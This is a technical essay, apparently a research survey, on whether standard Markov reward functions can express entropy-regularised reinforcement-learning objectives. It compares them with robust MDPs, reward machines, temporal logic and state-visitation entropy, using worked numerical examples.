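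To prove this, suppose every action in every state has a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the return is then 10 whatever the agent does. Changing the transition probabilities can't affect it, so the regulariser must be zero. The regulariser doesn't depend on the reward, so it must also be zero for every other reward. An entropy bonus doesn't meet this condition. With τ = 1 and two actions, an agent that always chooses between them by tossing a fair coin would have a value of 10 + 6.93 = 16.93.

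A regulariser that accounts for uncertainty about transitions must therefore depend on the reward. In Derman and colleagues' formula, this dependence comes through the value function, because reaching the wrong state does more harm when some states have much higher values than others. Their simplest version measures the size of the values rather than the differences between them, so it applies a penalty even when every reward is the same. This is possible because it allows altered transition probabilities that don't sum to one.

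Entropy can still give a lower bound on an agent's worst-case return when transitions change, though not its exact value. But it gives no general protection against bad luck. Ashlag and colleagues prove that for any positive temperature and any amount M, there is an MDP in which the best regularised policy does worse than the best unregularised one by M, when both are judged by the average of their worst outcomes. An entropy bonus favours varied actions, which may make returns more variable.

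### Whether a set of rewards counts as a reward

Taking the minimum over the opponent's set gives every policy its value under the regularised objective, and therefore gives the correct ranking and best policies. In an environment where the agent has a real choice, no single reward in an entropy opponent's set gives the correct values, ranking or best policies, because each is a standard reward and the nonlinearity comes entirely from the minimum.

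A finite set of rewards can't match the regularised objective exactly either, because the lower edge of finitely many lines has corners, while the entropy curve is smooth. But it can come close. In the running example, the five rewards with q = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give every policy a worst-case return within 0.106 of its regularised value.

The set and the minimum together shouldn't count as a standard reward specification, because the reward for a transition changes with the policy. This is consistent with the field's usual terminology. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an ordinary MDP a single reward function, treats robust MDPs as a separate model, and identifies them with a kind of two-player game.

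There is also a practical reason to keep the terms apart. By Husain and colleagues' theorem, any well-behaved concave function of the occupancies can be written with an opponent who chooses the reward. If that counted as expressing an objective with a standard reward, standard rewards would also express Skalse and Abate's rule of ranking policies by their worst return across two rewards, which is one of the clearest examples of an objective now classed as inexpressible. The distinction in the negative results between objectives that standard rewards can and can't express would almost disappear.

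Still, assuming an opponent gives a possible reason to randomise, which treating a distribution as an action doesn't. Someone unsure which reward is right may sensibly spread the risk. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a similar kind of caution, in which a person unsure of the probabilities judges each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of estimates. Their axioms include a weaker form of the independence axiom and require a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either. An agent with an entropy bonus meets that requirement, so its preference for a coin flip need not be a mistake.

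Whether this justifies a particular regulariser depends on how closely the rewards the designer considers plausible resemble those the opponent can choose. The KL set is rather unusual in this respect. In the running example with a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the opponent can cut the first action's reward by 0.6 only if it raises the second's by at least 1.73, and it can never cut the first by as much as 0.7. A designer who worries that the reward is too high for every action gets no protection, because the opponent can't lower all the rewards in a state at once.

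## Whether the best policy or the whole ranking must match

No standard reward can express an objective with an entropy bonus, under any meaning of "express", but with some other regularisers the answer depends on how much of the objective the reward must reproduce. A designer who has a particular learner in mind may need less than a full match, or something slightly different from one.

### Alice's task and Bob's reward

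Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. They ask what a task is before asking whether a reward can convey it, and they consider three kinds:

- a set of acceptable policies, which must all come out better than the rest;
- a policy ordering, which ranks policies and may leave some pairs unranked;
- a trajectory ordering, which ranks runs of a fixed length, for example by preferring a safe arrival at the goal within thirty steps.

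They use a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another to explain why they go beyond a single best policy. Bob can work out the best policy from the instruction "Reach the goal as fast as possible", but not that walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

Abel and colleagues prove that each kind includes tasks that no standard reward can convey in some environment. Their plain-language account gives the example of an agent that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Any reward that makes both policies optimal also makes both directions optimal on every square. An agent that goes clockwise on one square and counterclockwise on the next, and so never gets anywhere, is then equally good under that reward.

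In one of the less troubling counterexamples, the only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the left state and action 1 in the right state. An agent that takes action 2 in the left state never reaches the right state, so a policy that takes action 2 in both states behaves identically, and no reward can separate the two. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a goal, because they assume that policies producing the same histories are equally good. They attribute the other counterexamples to a violation of temporal γ-indifference. One of these is an "exclusive or" task, in which the agent must act differently in two states.

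An entropy bonus doesn't have the problem of unreached states, since randomness in a state the agent never visits adds no bonus. It also isn't among Abel and colleagues' tasks, because they consider only deterministic policies and the best policy under an entropy bonus is random. Their theorem therefore neither implies the result about regularisers nor follows from it.

### Better than the rest, or equally good

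A task designer who specifies a set of acceptable policies can require all of them to be exactly optimal, or can let their returns differ as long as each beats every unacceptable policy. Abel and colleagues show that a reward function can sometimes meet the looser requirement when none can meet the stricter one.

Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two states whatever it does, and takes action 1 or action 2 in each. Alice accepts every deterministic policy except the one that always takes action 2. With γ = 0.9, the starting state has an occupancy of 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 and the other state has 4.74. A reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 gives these returns:

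| Where the agent takes action 1 | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Both states | 10 | Yes |
| Starting state only | 5.26 | Yes |
| Other state only | 4.74 | Yes |
| Neither state | 0 | No |

Every acceptable policy beats the unacceptable one. But no reward can make the three acceptable policies tie and still rank the fourth below them. If switching to action 2 in the starting state does not change the return, and neither does switching in the other state, then switching in both does not change it either, so the unacceptable policy ties with the rest.

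Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives an exact condition for the looser requirement, and the condition also applies to random policies. Given finite lists of good and bad policies, some standard reward puts every good policy above a threshold and every bad one below it if and only if no weighted average of the good policies' occupancies equals a weighted average of the bad ones'. The softmax policy of the running example, with p = 0.731, fails this condition because it is an average of the two pure policies.

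However, two rewards, each with a threshold, can single out the softmax policy. Suppose one reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, the other is the reverse, and their expected returns must be at least 0.731 and 0.269 respectively. Only the softmax policy meets both requirements (taking those figures as exact). This is a constrained problem rather than a standard one, and it determines only which policy is acceptable, without ranking the others.

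### Finding the reward, or showing there is none

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward when one exists and otherwise report that none does. A policy's return is the sum of its occupancies times the unknown rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the rewards. The algorithms use linear programming to find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest possible margin. If that margin is zero, the task can't be expressed.

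For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. This is enough because a learner can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time without lowering its return. A path that starts outside the set must pass through a neighbour before entering it. If that neighbour is worse than every acceptable policy, so is the starting policy, because its return is no higher than the neighbour's. With 20 states and 3 actions there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, but each acceptable policy has at most 40 neighbours.

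The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the task if rewards can take any value. If rewards can take only a fixed, finite set of values, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried. Their default environment had four states, three actions and γ = 0.95, with two acceptable policies per set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and more failed when the acceptable policies had to be equally good. Failures also became more common as the sets grew and as the policies in them became less alike. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose. The results may also not carry over to people's actual tasks, which presumably aren't random.

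In a second experiment they designed a reward for two very cautious policies on the grid with the fire, where the agent slips sideways 35 per cent of the time. Under these policies, an agent next to the fire chooses a safe direction and waits for a slip to carry it forward. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, a Q-learning agent with the designed reward quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended slightly further from them. The usual reward favours a different policy, so this is hardly a defect.

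When no reward works, the cause may be that the agent can't observe enough. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest using the algorithms to detect states that contain too little information for the task. More informative states would help the agent circling the grid, which needs to know which way it was going, but they wouldn't help with an entropy bonus, which standard rewards can't express even in a single decision, where there is nothing to remember.

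### Why a random policy is never the only best one

Skalse and Abate call the problem of finding a reward "rather trivial" when the task is a single deterministic policy, because some reward always makes that policy best. A random policy can never be the only best one. Under any reward that makes it best, every action it takes in a state it reaches is a best action there, so a deterministic policy that always takes one of those actions in each state has the same return. If the random policy mixes two actions in each of ten states, 1,024 deterministic policies tie with it.

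A constant reward makes a random policy optimal only because it makes every policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention this as a pathological case, since a constant reward would explain any behaviour.

Ties of this kind are common in practice. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) considers models trained on mathematics problems with a reward for correct responses. It proves that without a regulariser, every distribution over the correct responses is equally good, so a model that always gives the same correct response does as well as one that gives a hundred different ones.

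How a learner handles near-ties then depends on its learning rule. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, under idealised learning, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a rate proportional to the difference in their rewards. If a small difference multiplies the ratio by ten in 100 updates, it multiplies it by a thousand in 300. The paper extends this conclusion to learners with an entropy bonus, but in a single choice with a fixed bonus weight τ, the logarithm should stop growing when it reaches the reward difference divided by τ. The paper proposes dividing the learning signal by each outcome's probability, which leads to outcomes in proportion to their rewards. The learning rule then produces a random policy, but expected return still doesn't rank it above the best deterministic policy.

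### A regulariser that sometimes fits

Quadratic entropy behaves differently from Shannon entropy. *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it as

½ Σₐ π(a|s) (1 − π(a|s))

which for two actions is the p(1 − p) of the earlier Tsallis example. Like Shannon entropy it is zero for a sure action and largest for an even mixture, but its slope stays finite as p approaches 1.

In that example, with rewards of 1 and 0 and τ = 0.5, the original reward already gives the right ranking and the right best policy. To see why, write out the value of a policy:

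p + 0.5 p(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5p²

The slope of this curve is 1.5 − p, which is positive from p = 0 to p = 1, so a policy that takes the first action more often is always better, as it is under the reward alone. The values differ, however. The coin flip has a value of 0.625 under the regularised objective and 0.5 under the reward. No other standard reward can match the regularised values at every p, because expected reward is a straight line in p.

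Whether the best policy is random depends on the rewards as well as the regulariser. If the two rewards differ by at least the regularisation weight τ, the best policy always takes the better action. If they differ by less, the best policy is random, and no standard reward can make it the only best policy. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) gives the general rule for which actions keep positive probability. As τ falls, fewer actions do, until only the best is left. *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that every action keeps positive probability if the regulariser's slope is infinite at zero probability, as it is for Shannon entropy.

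The ranking can also stop matching when there is more than one starting state, even if the best policy still matches. Suppose there are two equally likely starting states, each offering a choice between rewards of 1 and 0. Under the regularised objective, taking the better action only in the first state has a value of 0.5, as does taking it only in the second, while flipping a coin in both states has a value of 0.625. The coin-flipping policy's occupancies are the average of the other two policies' occupancies, so any standard reward that gives those two equal values must give it the same value and cannot rank it above them.

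Adding a third action breaks the ranking even with one state. Write μ for the list of action probabilities and r for the list of rewards. Completing the square gives

Σₐ μ(a) r(a) + (τ/2)(1 − Σₐ μ(a)²) = constant − (τ/2) Σₐ (μ(a) − r(a)/τ)²

The regularised objective therefore ranks policies by how close they are to the point r/τ, and policies of equal value lie on a circle or sphere around it. With two actions, the policies form a line segment. If the point on the segment closest to r/τ is one of its ends, moving towards that end always improves the policy, as it would under a standard reward. With three actions, the policies form a triangle, and the curves of equal value are arcs. The midpoint between two policies on the same arc is closer to r/τ, so it is better than both. A standard reward that gives the two policies equal value must give their midpoint that value too. The ranking therefore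 never matches that of a standard reward when there are three or more actions, whatever the rewards and however small the regularisation weight.

| Regulariser and choice, with τ = 0.5 | Same values? | Same ranking? | Same best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic; rewards 1 and 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quadratic; the same choice in two starting states | No | No | Yes |
| Quadratic; rewards 1, 0 and 0 | No | No | Yes |
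| Quadratic; rewards 1, 0.8 and 0 | No | No | No |
| Shannon; rewards 1 and 0 | No | No | No |

In the fourth row, the best policy takes the first two actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and never takes the third. A standard reward function can thus replace quadratic entropy in many problems if only the best policy must match, but in very few if the whole ranking must match, as Subramani and colleagues require.

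### Rewards for a learner that already has a bonus

So far, the replacement reward has had to work for a learner that only maximises expected return. If the designer knows that the learner will add its own entropy bonus, they can choose the reward to account for it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, use a definition of the reward design problem that allows for this. It has an environment, a set of candidate rewards, a learning algorithm, and a fitness function that scores policies by how well they do the task. The designer looks for the reward R that maximises

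F(π_R)

where F is the fitness function here, not a regulariser, and π_R is the policy that the algorithm actually reaches when it trains on R. The reward doesn't have to resemble the fitness function. Liu and colleagues have a language model write reward components, train a policy on each combination, and keep the components that work. On 17 simulated robotics tasks, their method beat earlier ones by 25.2 per cent in locomotion and 6.6 per cent in manipulation.

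For a learner with an entropy bonus of known weight τ, there is an exact solution whenever the designer wants a particular policy that gives every action some probability. The reward is

r(s,a) = τ ln π_target(a|s)

This is a standard reward, because the target is fixed in advance. The learner adds its own bonus, which averages −τ ln π(a|s), so what it maximises is

Jτ(π) = −τ E[ Σₜ γᵗ KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π_target(·|sₜ)) ]

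This is zero if the learner follows the target policy in every state it reaches, and negative otherwise. The target is therefore the only best policy, except that actions in unreached states can differ. The reward doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it works in every environment with those states and actions.

Rock, paper, scissors is a good test of the formula because standard rewards fail there for an ordinary learner. For a learner with an entropy bonus, the formula gives every move the same reward, τ ln(1/3). A constant reward makes every policy best for the ordinary learner, but with the entropy bonus it makes the uniform policy the only best one.

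But the reward produces the target policy only for the learner it was designed for. Suppose the target policy takes the first of two actions with probability 0.9 and the designer assumes a regularisation weight of τ = 1, so the rewards are −0.105 and −2.303. If the learner's weight is actually 0.5, it takes the first action with probability 0.988. If the weight is 2, the probability is 0.75, and a learner without regularisation always takes the first action.

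The formula for the reward depends on the regulariser. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows how to recover a reward from a policy for any strongly convex, differentiable regulariser. With quadratic entropy and a single decision, each action's reward is τ times its probability under the target policy. At τ = 0.5, rewards of 0.35 and 0.15 give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while rewards of 0.5 and 0 make the first action certain. Under Shannon entropy, no finite gap between the rewards makes the first action certain, but a gap of about 4.6τ gives it a probability of 99 per cent.

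The construction is more useful for answering a theoretical question than for building a robot, because a designer who can write down the target policy doesn't need to train anything. Bowling and colleagues make a related complaint about defining goals as policies, which leaves the agent with little to do except carry them out. The construction does show that a standard reward can convey a random policy, provided the learner supplies the nonlinear part.

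### When the learner stops short

A unique best policy has limited use if the learner can't reach it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained learners with a reward for valid outputs and a KL penalty for diverging from a base model. As the reward's weight grows, an unrestricted learner would approach the base model's distribution over valid outputs. But these learners could choose each symbol based only on the previous one.

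Across eight random base models, validity rose towards 100 per cent, but the learners lost nearly all their variety and moved away from the target distribution. Policies much closer to the target existed within the same restricted family, though the closest by a standard measure produced valid outputs only 43 per cent of the time on average. A designer who wants validity above all would therefore prefer what the learners found, but one who chose the objective for its ideal optimum would not. Checking that optimum alone would not have revealed this problem.

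For an ordinary learner, the designer can improve the ranking without changing the best policy. If three actions have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and the third is dangerous, lowering its reward to −10 leaves the first action best and ranks mistakes involving the third far below other mistakes.

With an entropy bonus, fixing the best policy also fixes the whole ranking. Cao and colleagues prove that, in a given environment, all the rewards that make a given policy optimal for such a learner differ only by potential-based shaping. Shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return from a given starting state, so it leaves the ranking unchanged. The learner therefore ranks policies by their discounted divergence from the best one, whether or not that is the right way to compare mistakes.

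Suppose the target takes a useful action with probability 0.90, a harmless one with 0.09 and a dangerous one with 0.01. Policies with lower divergence rank higher.

| Learner's policy (useful, harmless, dangerous) | Divergence from the target | Divergence if the target's dangerous probability is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) | 0.048 | 0.053 |
| Risky (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) | 0.031 | 0.118 |

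With the original target, the risky policy ranks higher, although it takes the dangerous action four times as often. If the designer moves most of the target's probability for the dangerous action to the harmless one, the order reverses. The best policy then differs slightly from the one the designer wanted, but a half-trained learner is much more likely to fail in an acceptable way.

A designer who expects the learner to stop short of the optimum should therefore care most about the order of the policies it might stop at, especially where a harmful policy could outrank a harmless one. The exact optimum matters less, and so do comparisons between policies the learner will never consider. Abel and colleagues' looser requirement, that every acceptable policy beat every unacceptable one, fits this priority better than requiring the acceptable ones to tie. In the two-state example, if a learner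 chooses among deterministic policies and gets within 9 of the best return, it can't end up with the unacceptable one.

The designer can also change the reward during training. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) develops a method in which an expert keeps adjusting the reward to suit the learner's current policy. This can speed up learning, but one fixed reward no longer defines the task, and the expert must already know the best policy.

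## Whether memory helps: reward machines and temporal logic

A standard reward gives the same number for the same transition, whatever happened earlier in the run. Many ordinary tasks don't fit that restriction. For example, an agent that delivers coffee should get a reward for reaching the office only if it has already picked up the coffee. A reward that depends on the history might also encourage randomness, since a long record of an agent's choices shows how varied they are. This partly works, but only for decisions the agent repeats, and only if the agent can't remember what it did.

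### How a reward machine works

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give the reward a memory by attaching a finite-state device to the environment. A reward machine has

- a finite set of machine states, including a starting state u₀ and possibly some final states that end the task;
- a transition function, which gives the next machine state from the current one and from events in the environment, such as "picked up coffee";
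- an ordinary reward function R(s,a,s′) for each machine state, which applies while the machine is in that state.

In the coffee task, the machine starts in a state where nothing earns a reward. Picking up the coffee moves it to a second state, where reaching the office earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Breaking one of the decorations on the floor ends the task with no reward.

The reward for reaching the office now depends on the history, but only through the machine's state u. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore treat the pair (s,u) as the state of a larger MDP. Taking action a in (s,u) leads to (s′,u′) with probability P(s′|s,a), where u′ is the machine state that follows u after that transition. The reward is the one the machine assigns to (s,a,s′) when in state u. Every policy has the same expected return in this larger MDP as in the original environment with the machine attached.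 A grid of 100 squares with a two-state machine becomes an ordinary MDP with 200 states, plus those in which the task is over. Any algorithm for ordinary MDPs can then learn the task, provided the agent observes both s and u.

This is a considerable advantage. Abel and Ho point out that much of the historical appeal of standard rewards comes from how easily algorithms can use them rather than from what they can express. Reward machines keep most of that convenience.

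A reward machine with one state is a standard reward function. With more states, it can express any pattern of events that a regular expression can describe, including sequences, loops and conditions. It can't count without limit, because it would need a new state for every number.

### Goals as statements about a run

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a goal as a statement about an infinite run. The statement is built from facts about single transitions, using "and", "or", "not" and the time operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The coffee task, for example, could be "not at the office until the agent has coffee, and eventually at the office". Subramani and colleagues score a run 1 if the statement is true of it and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value is the probability that its run makes the statement true.

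Because each run either succeeds or fails, no LTL formula can put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment, whereas rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can. But LTL can express absolute requirements. Suppose an agent can stay where it is or leave for good, and the formula is "never leave". A policy that always stays has a value of 1. A policy that leaves with probability 0.001 at each step is certain to leave eventually, so its value is 0. With a reward of 1 for each step spent staying and γ = 0.9, the two policies have discounted returns of 10 and 9.91. Subramani and colleagues prove that no reward machine can reproduce the sudden drop from 1 to 0, because a small enough change in the policy changes its discounted return only slightly.

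### The "exclusive or" task

A short memory is enough to express a task that neither standard rewards nor regularisers can express. In Proposition B.31 of Subramani and colleagues, adapted from an example by Abel and colleagues, the agent alternates between a left and a right state whatever it does. It starts in either state with equal probability and chooses action 1 or action 2 at each step. The designer wants it to choose different actions in the two states. If (1,2) denotes the policy that takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, then (1,2) and (2,1) should rank equally, above (1,1) and (2,2), which should also rank equally.

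With γ = 0.9, each state has an occupancy of 5, so a standard reward gives a policy 5 times its reward on the left plus 5 times its reward on the right. Two of the required comparisons contradict each other:

- (1,2) beats (1,1) only if action 2 has the higher reward on the right.
- (2,1) beats (2,2) only if action 1 has the higher reward on the right.

A regulariser doesn't help. All four policies are deterministic, so F is one fixed number when the agent is certain to take action 1 and another when it is certain to take action 2. Subtracting τ times these numbers only changes the net reward of each action on the right, and the two comparisons still require opposite orders of those net rewards. A KL penalty fails for the same reason, even though its reference policy can differ between states. These regularisers depend on the action probabilities in one state at a time, while the task is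 about how two states compare.

A reward machine only needs to store the last action. It has a starting state and one state for each possible last action, 1 or 2, and it gives a reward of 1 whenever the new action differs from the last. The actions alternate under (1,2) and (2,1), so the agent gets nothing at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The agent gets 0 under (1,1) and (2,2).

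LTL also succeeds. The proof uses the formula "if the action is 1, the next action is 2, and if the action is 2, the next action is 1". As written, the formula has no "always" in front, so it applies only to the first two actions of the run, but this is enough to give (1,2) and (2,1) a value of 1 and the other two policies a value of 0.

### Paying for a change of action

Now put the same machine in an environment with a single state, where the agent chooses between the two actions over and over again. A stationary policy takes action 1 with the same probability p at every step. Two successive actions differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected return is

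γ/(1 − γ) × 2p(1 − p)

With γ = 0.9 this is 18p(1 − p). Always taking the same action earns 0 and choosing between the two with a fair coin earns 4.5, so the reward machine ranks a mixture of the two actions above either action alone, which no standard reward can do here.

Quadratic entropy for two actions is p(1 − p), so a bonus of weight τ at every step has a discounted total of τp(1 − p)/(1 − γ). This equals the formula above when τ = 2γ, which is 1.8 in this example. For any other weight, the designer can give a reward of τ/(2γ) for switching. Ordinary rewards for the two actions can be added, and every stationary policy then has exactly its regularised value. The construction also works with more than two actions, because the probability that two successive actions differ is always twice the quadratic entropy.

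Shannon entropy is harder to reproduce because its slope becomes infinite as p approaches 0, while the discounted return from a finite reward machine always has a finite slope. No such machine can match the entropy exactly, but a large one can come close. It can store the most recent actions and give a reward equal to the entropy of their proportions. If it stores the last ten, a policy that flips a fair coin between two actions receives an average reward of 0.640 per step after the first ten actions, compared with a true entropy of 0.693. This machine needs about a thousand states, and storing more actions improves the approximation.

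The earlier proof for fully observed MDPs doesn't rule this out, because the agent in this example can't see everything that affects its reward. Each state of the larger MDP includes the machine's state, but a policy that depends only on the environment's state has to use the same p in every machine state. Changing p therefore changes the agent's behaviour in several states at once, as it did at the two identical-looking junctions.

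The construction is also less exact in environments with several states. The machine would have to store the agent's last action in each one, and how soon the agent returns to a state may depend on what it did there. If the agent visits a state only once, there is no earlier choice to compare with the current one.

### When the agent has a memory too

If the agent can also remember its last action, it can alternate between the two actions and earn 9, twice as much as the fair coin, without any randomness. The entropy approximation has the same weakness. An agent that alternates always has five of each action among the last ten, so it earns the full 0.693 per step, more than the coin it was supposed to imitate. Both machines reward variety in the agent's actions, even when the sequence is predictable.

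Adding ordinary rewards for the actions doesn't change this. If action 1 gives a reward of 1, action 2 gives 0 and each switch adds another 1, the best stationary policy takes action 1 with probability 0.778 and has a return of 10.89. An agent that starts with action 1 and then alternates gets 14.26.

An agent that remembers its full history can choose separate action probabilities after each history, and each history occurs at most once in a run. If two policies differ only in what they do after one history, mixing them at that point gives a weighted average of their distributions over runs, so for any score assigned to complete runs, the mixture's expected score lies between theirs. Therefore, no reward machine or LTL formula can make such an agent strictly prefer to randomise after any history. An entropy bonus can, because it depends on the agent's action probabilities.

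Whether the reward machine reproduces a regulariser therefore depends on which policies the designer wants to rank. For stationary policies in the one-state example, it reproduces quadratic entropy exactly. But Toro Icarte and colleagues intend the agent to observe the machine's state, since without it the agent may lack the information to choose between looking for coffee and looking for the office. Hiding that state to force the agent to randomise gives up one of the main reasons for using a reward machine, so I think the construction is more interesting as a counterexample than as a way to replace regularisers.

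Subramani and colleagues restrict their comparison to stationary policies but discuss what would change without that restriction. Every negative result would still hold, as would many of the positive results, including the simpler ones. Some positive results would fail because a stationary policy's occupancies determine the probabilities of all its runs, which is no longer true once policies have memory.

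In the one-state example, an agent that chooses its first action with a fair coin and then alternates has an occupancy of 5 for each action, as does an agent that tosses a coin at every step. The reward machine gives the first agent 9 and the second 4.5, so no ranking based only on occupancies can reproduce the reward machine's ranking. Subramani and colleagues' table of results for history-dependent policies still has gaps.

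### A decision with no history

Memory doesn't help when the agent makes only one choice, even with stationary policies. In the running example, with rewards of 1 and 0 and an entropy bonus of weight 1, a reward machine is still in its starting state when the agent acts. It may give rewards afterwards, but each action still leads to a fixed total. The value of choosing between the actions by coin flip is the average of the two totals, so it can't be higher than both.

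The same is true of LTL and of limit-average rewards, where a policy's value is its long-run average reward per step, without discounting. Subramani and colleagues prove that all three are special cases of scoring complete runs and averaging the scores. Their three-policy example therefore shows that none of them can express every regularised objective.

### Where regularisers stand among the 17 formalisms

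Regularised reinforcement learning is incomparable with reward machines, LTL and limit-average rewards, which means that each can produce some rankings that regularisers can't, and the reverse. It is also incomparable with what Subramani and colleagues call outer nonlinear Markov rewards, in which the designer applies a function f to a policy's expected return:

J(π) = f( E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] )

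Such a function works in the running example, where the expected return without the bonus is p. If f(x) = x + H(x), where H(x) is the entropy of a choice made with probability x, every policy gets exactly its regularised value. An outer function also solves the "exclusive or" task. Let the reward be −1 for action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, and +1 for the other two choices. With γ = 0.9, the policies (1,2) and (2,1) have returns of −10 and 10, while (1,1) and (2,2) both have 0. Taking the absolute value gives the required ranking.

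Proposition B.38 shows that outer functions fail with three actions, because the expected return no longer identifies the action probabilities. Suppose the designer gives the actions rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1. Always taking the second action has an expected return of 0.4, and so does taking the third with probability 0.4 and the first with probability 0.6. Every outer function f gives these two policies the same value, although their entropies are 0 and 0.673. If two of the rewards are equal instead, f gives the same value to always taking either of those actions and to a coin flip between them. The printed proof uses a different regulariser, which counts the actions with zero probability, but the argument also works for Shannon entropy.

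Proposition B.39 gives a limit-average ranking that regularisers can't produce. In the first of two states, the agent can take A or B, both of which lead to the second. There it can take C to go back or D to stay. It starts in either state with equal probability. The reward is 1 for A, 2 for D and 0 for B and C. If the agent takes D, its long-run average reward is 2 with either A or B, because it takes A or B at most once. If it takes C, the average is 0.5 with A and 0 with B.

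A discounted objective counts that single early step, so the two policies that take D can tie only if A and B have the same net reward, including the regulariser. But then the two policies that take C also tie, although the one with A should be better.

The table shows which formalisms can produce each ranking of the policies described. A reward machine can produce the last ranking by rewarding A only after the agent has taken C. In LTL, "the agent takes D at some point, or its first action is A" gives values of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.

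| Ranking | Regularised objective | Reward machine | LTL | Limit average | Function of the expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Exclusive or" | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| One choice between two actions; coin flip above both | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| One choice among three actions; higher entropy is better | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A or B matters with C but not with D | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

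Subramani and colleagues conclude that each of these five formalisms can express some ranking that none of the other four can. Functions of a policy's occupancy measure can express all of them, at least for stationary policies, but may be much harder to optimise.

### Machines with larger memories

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) asked whether every LTL goal could become a reward machine with limit-average rewards without changing which policies are best. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that every LTL goal can, and that reward functions without a machine are not enough, even if the designer knows the transition probabilities. The machine has to read the environment's actual states and actions, because labels such as "coffee" don't provide enough information, as the 2021 paper had already shown.

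Neither reward machines nor LTL can express every ranking of policies that the other can. A reward machine can give three successful runs different rewards, which an LTL formula can't do. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes reward machines as less expressive than LTL because they can't specify patterns over infinite sequences, but it compares the patterns each can recognise, not the policy rankings each can express.

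*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the machine more memory by adding a stack, a list that the machine can add to or remove from only at the top. In one task, an agent has to find treasure in a maze and return by the same route. The machine puts each outward move on the stack, then checks each return move against the top item. A finite reward machine can't do this for routes of every length.

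A stack can add many states. With four directions, a route of ten moves has 4¹⁰ possible stacks, more than a million, and an agent that sees the whole stack may need to learn what to do for each. In the maze, the agent needs to see only the top item, and Varricchione and colleagues give a test for when a partial view is enough. They also discuss an earlier design that uses counters instead of a stack. With two or more counters, it can recognise any pattern that a computer program can, but the counters may also multiply the number of states.

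*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) instead specifies rewards in a language that can store values and refer to them later. It gives a numerical task where a designer can build a standard reward machine for any particular number N, but no single one works for every N.

Neither more memory nor random rewards remove the limit on one-off decisions. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends reward machines to noisy rewards, such as a payment for ore that varies between deliveries. Replacing each reward with its average, given the history, leaves every policy's expected return unchanged and makes the objective a fixed score for each run again. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) goes beyond regular patterns to tasks such as doing one thing n times and then another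 thing n times, but its agent still maximises the expected score of a complete run, so the same limit applies.

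## Regularisers on the states an agent visits

An entropy bonus makes an agent vary its actions, but a designer may care more about where the agent goes. A robot that turns left or right at random can stay in one corner of a building, while a robot on a fixed route can visit every room. To favour the second robot, the designer has to score the states that the policy visits overall.

### Entropy over states

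Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, proposed such a score for an agent that has no reward and should simply see as much of its environment as possible. Let d(s) be the policy's total occupancy of state s multiplied by 1 − γ, so that the values for all states sum to one. This is the discounted share of time the agent spends in s. The agent maximises the visitation entropy

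H(d) = − Σₛ d(s) ln d(s)

which is highest when the agent divides its time equally among all states.

Suppose an agent starts in a hallway, chooses once between a left room and a right room, and stays there for good. Leaving the hallway out of the count, the visitation entropy is 0 if the agent always picks the same room and 0.693 if it tosses a fair coin. (Counting the hallway multiplies every policy's figure by γ and adds the same constant, so the ranking stays the same.)

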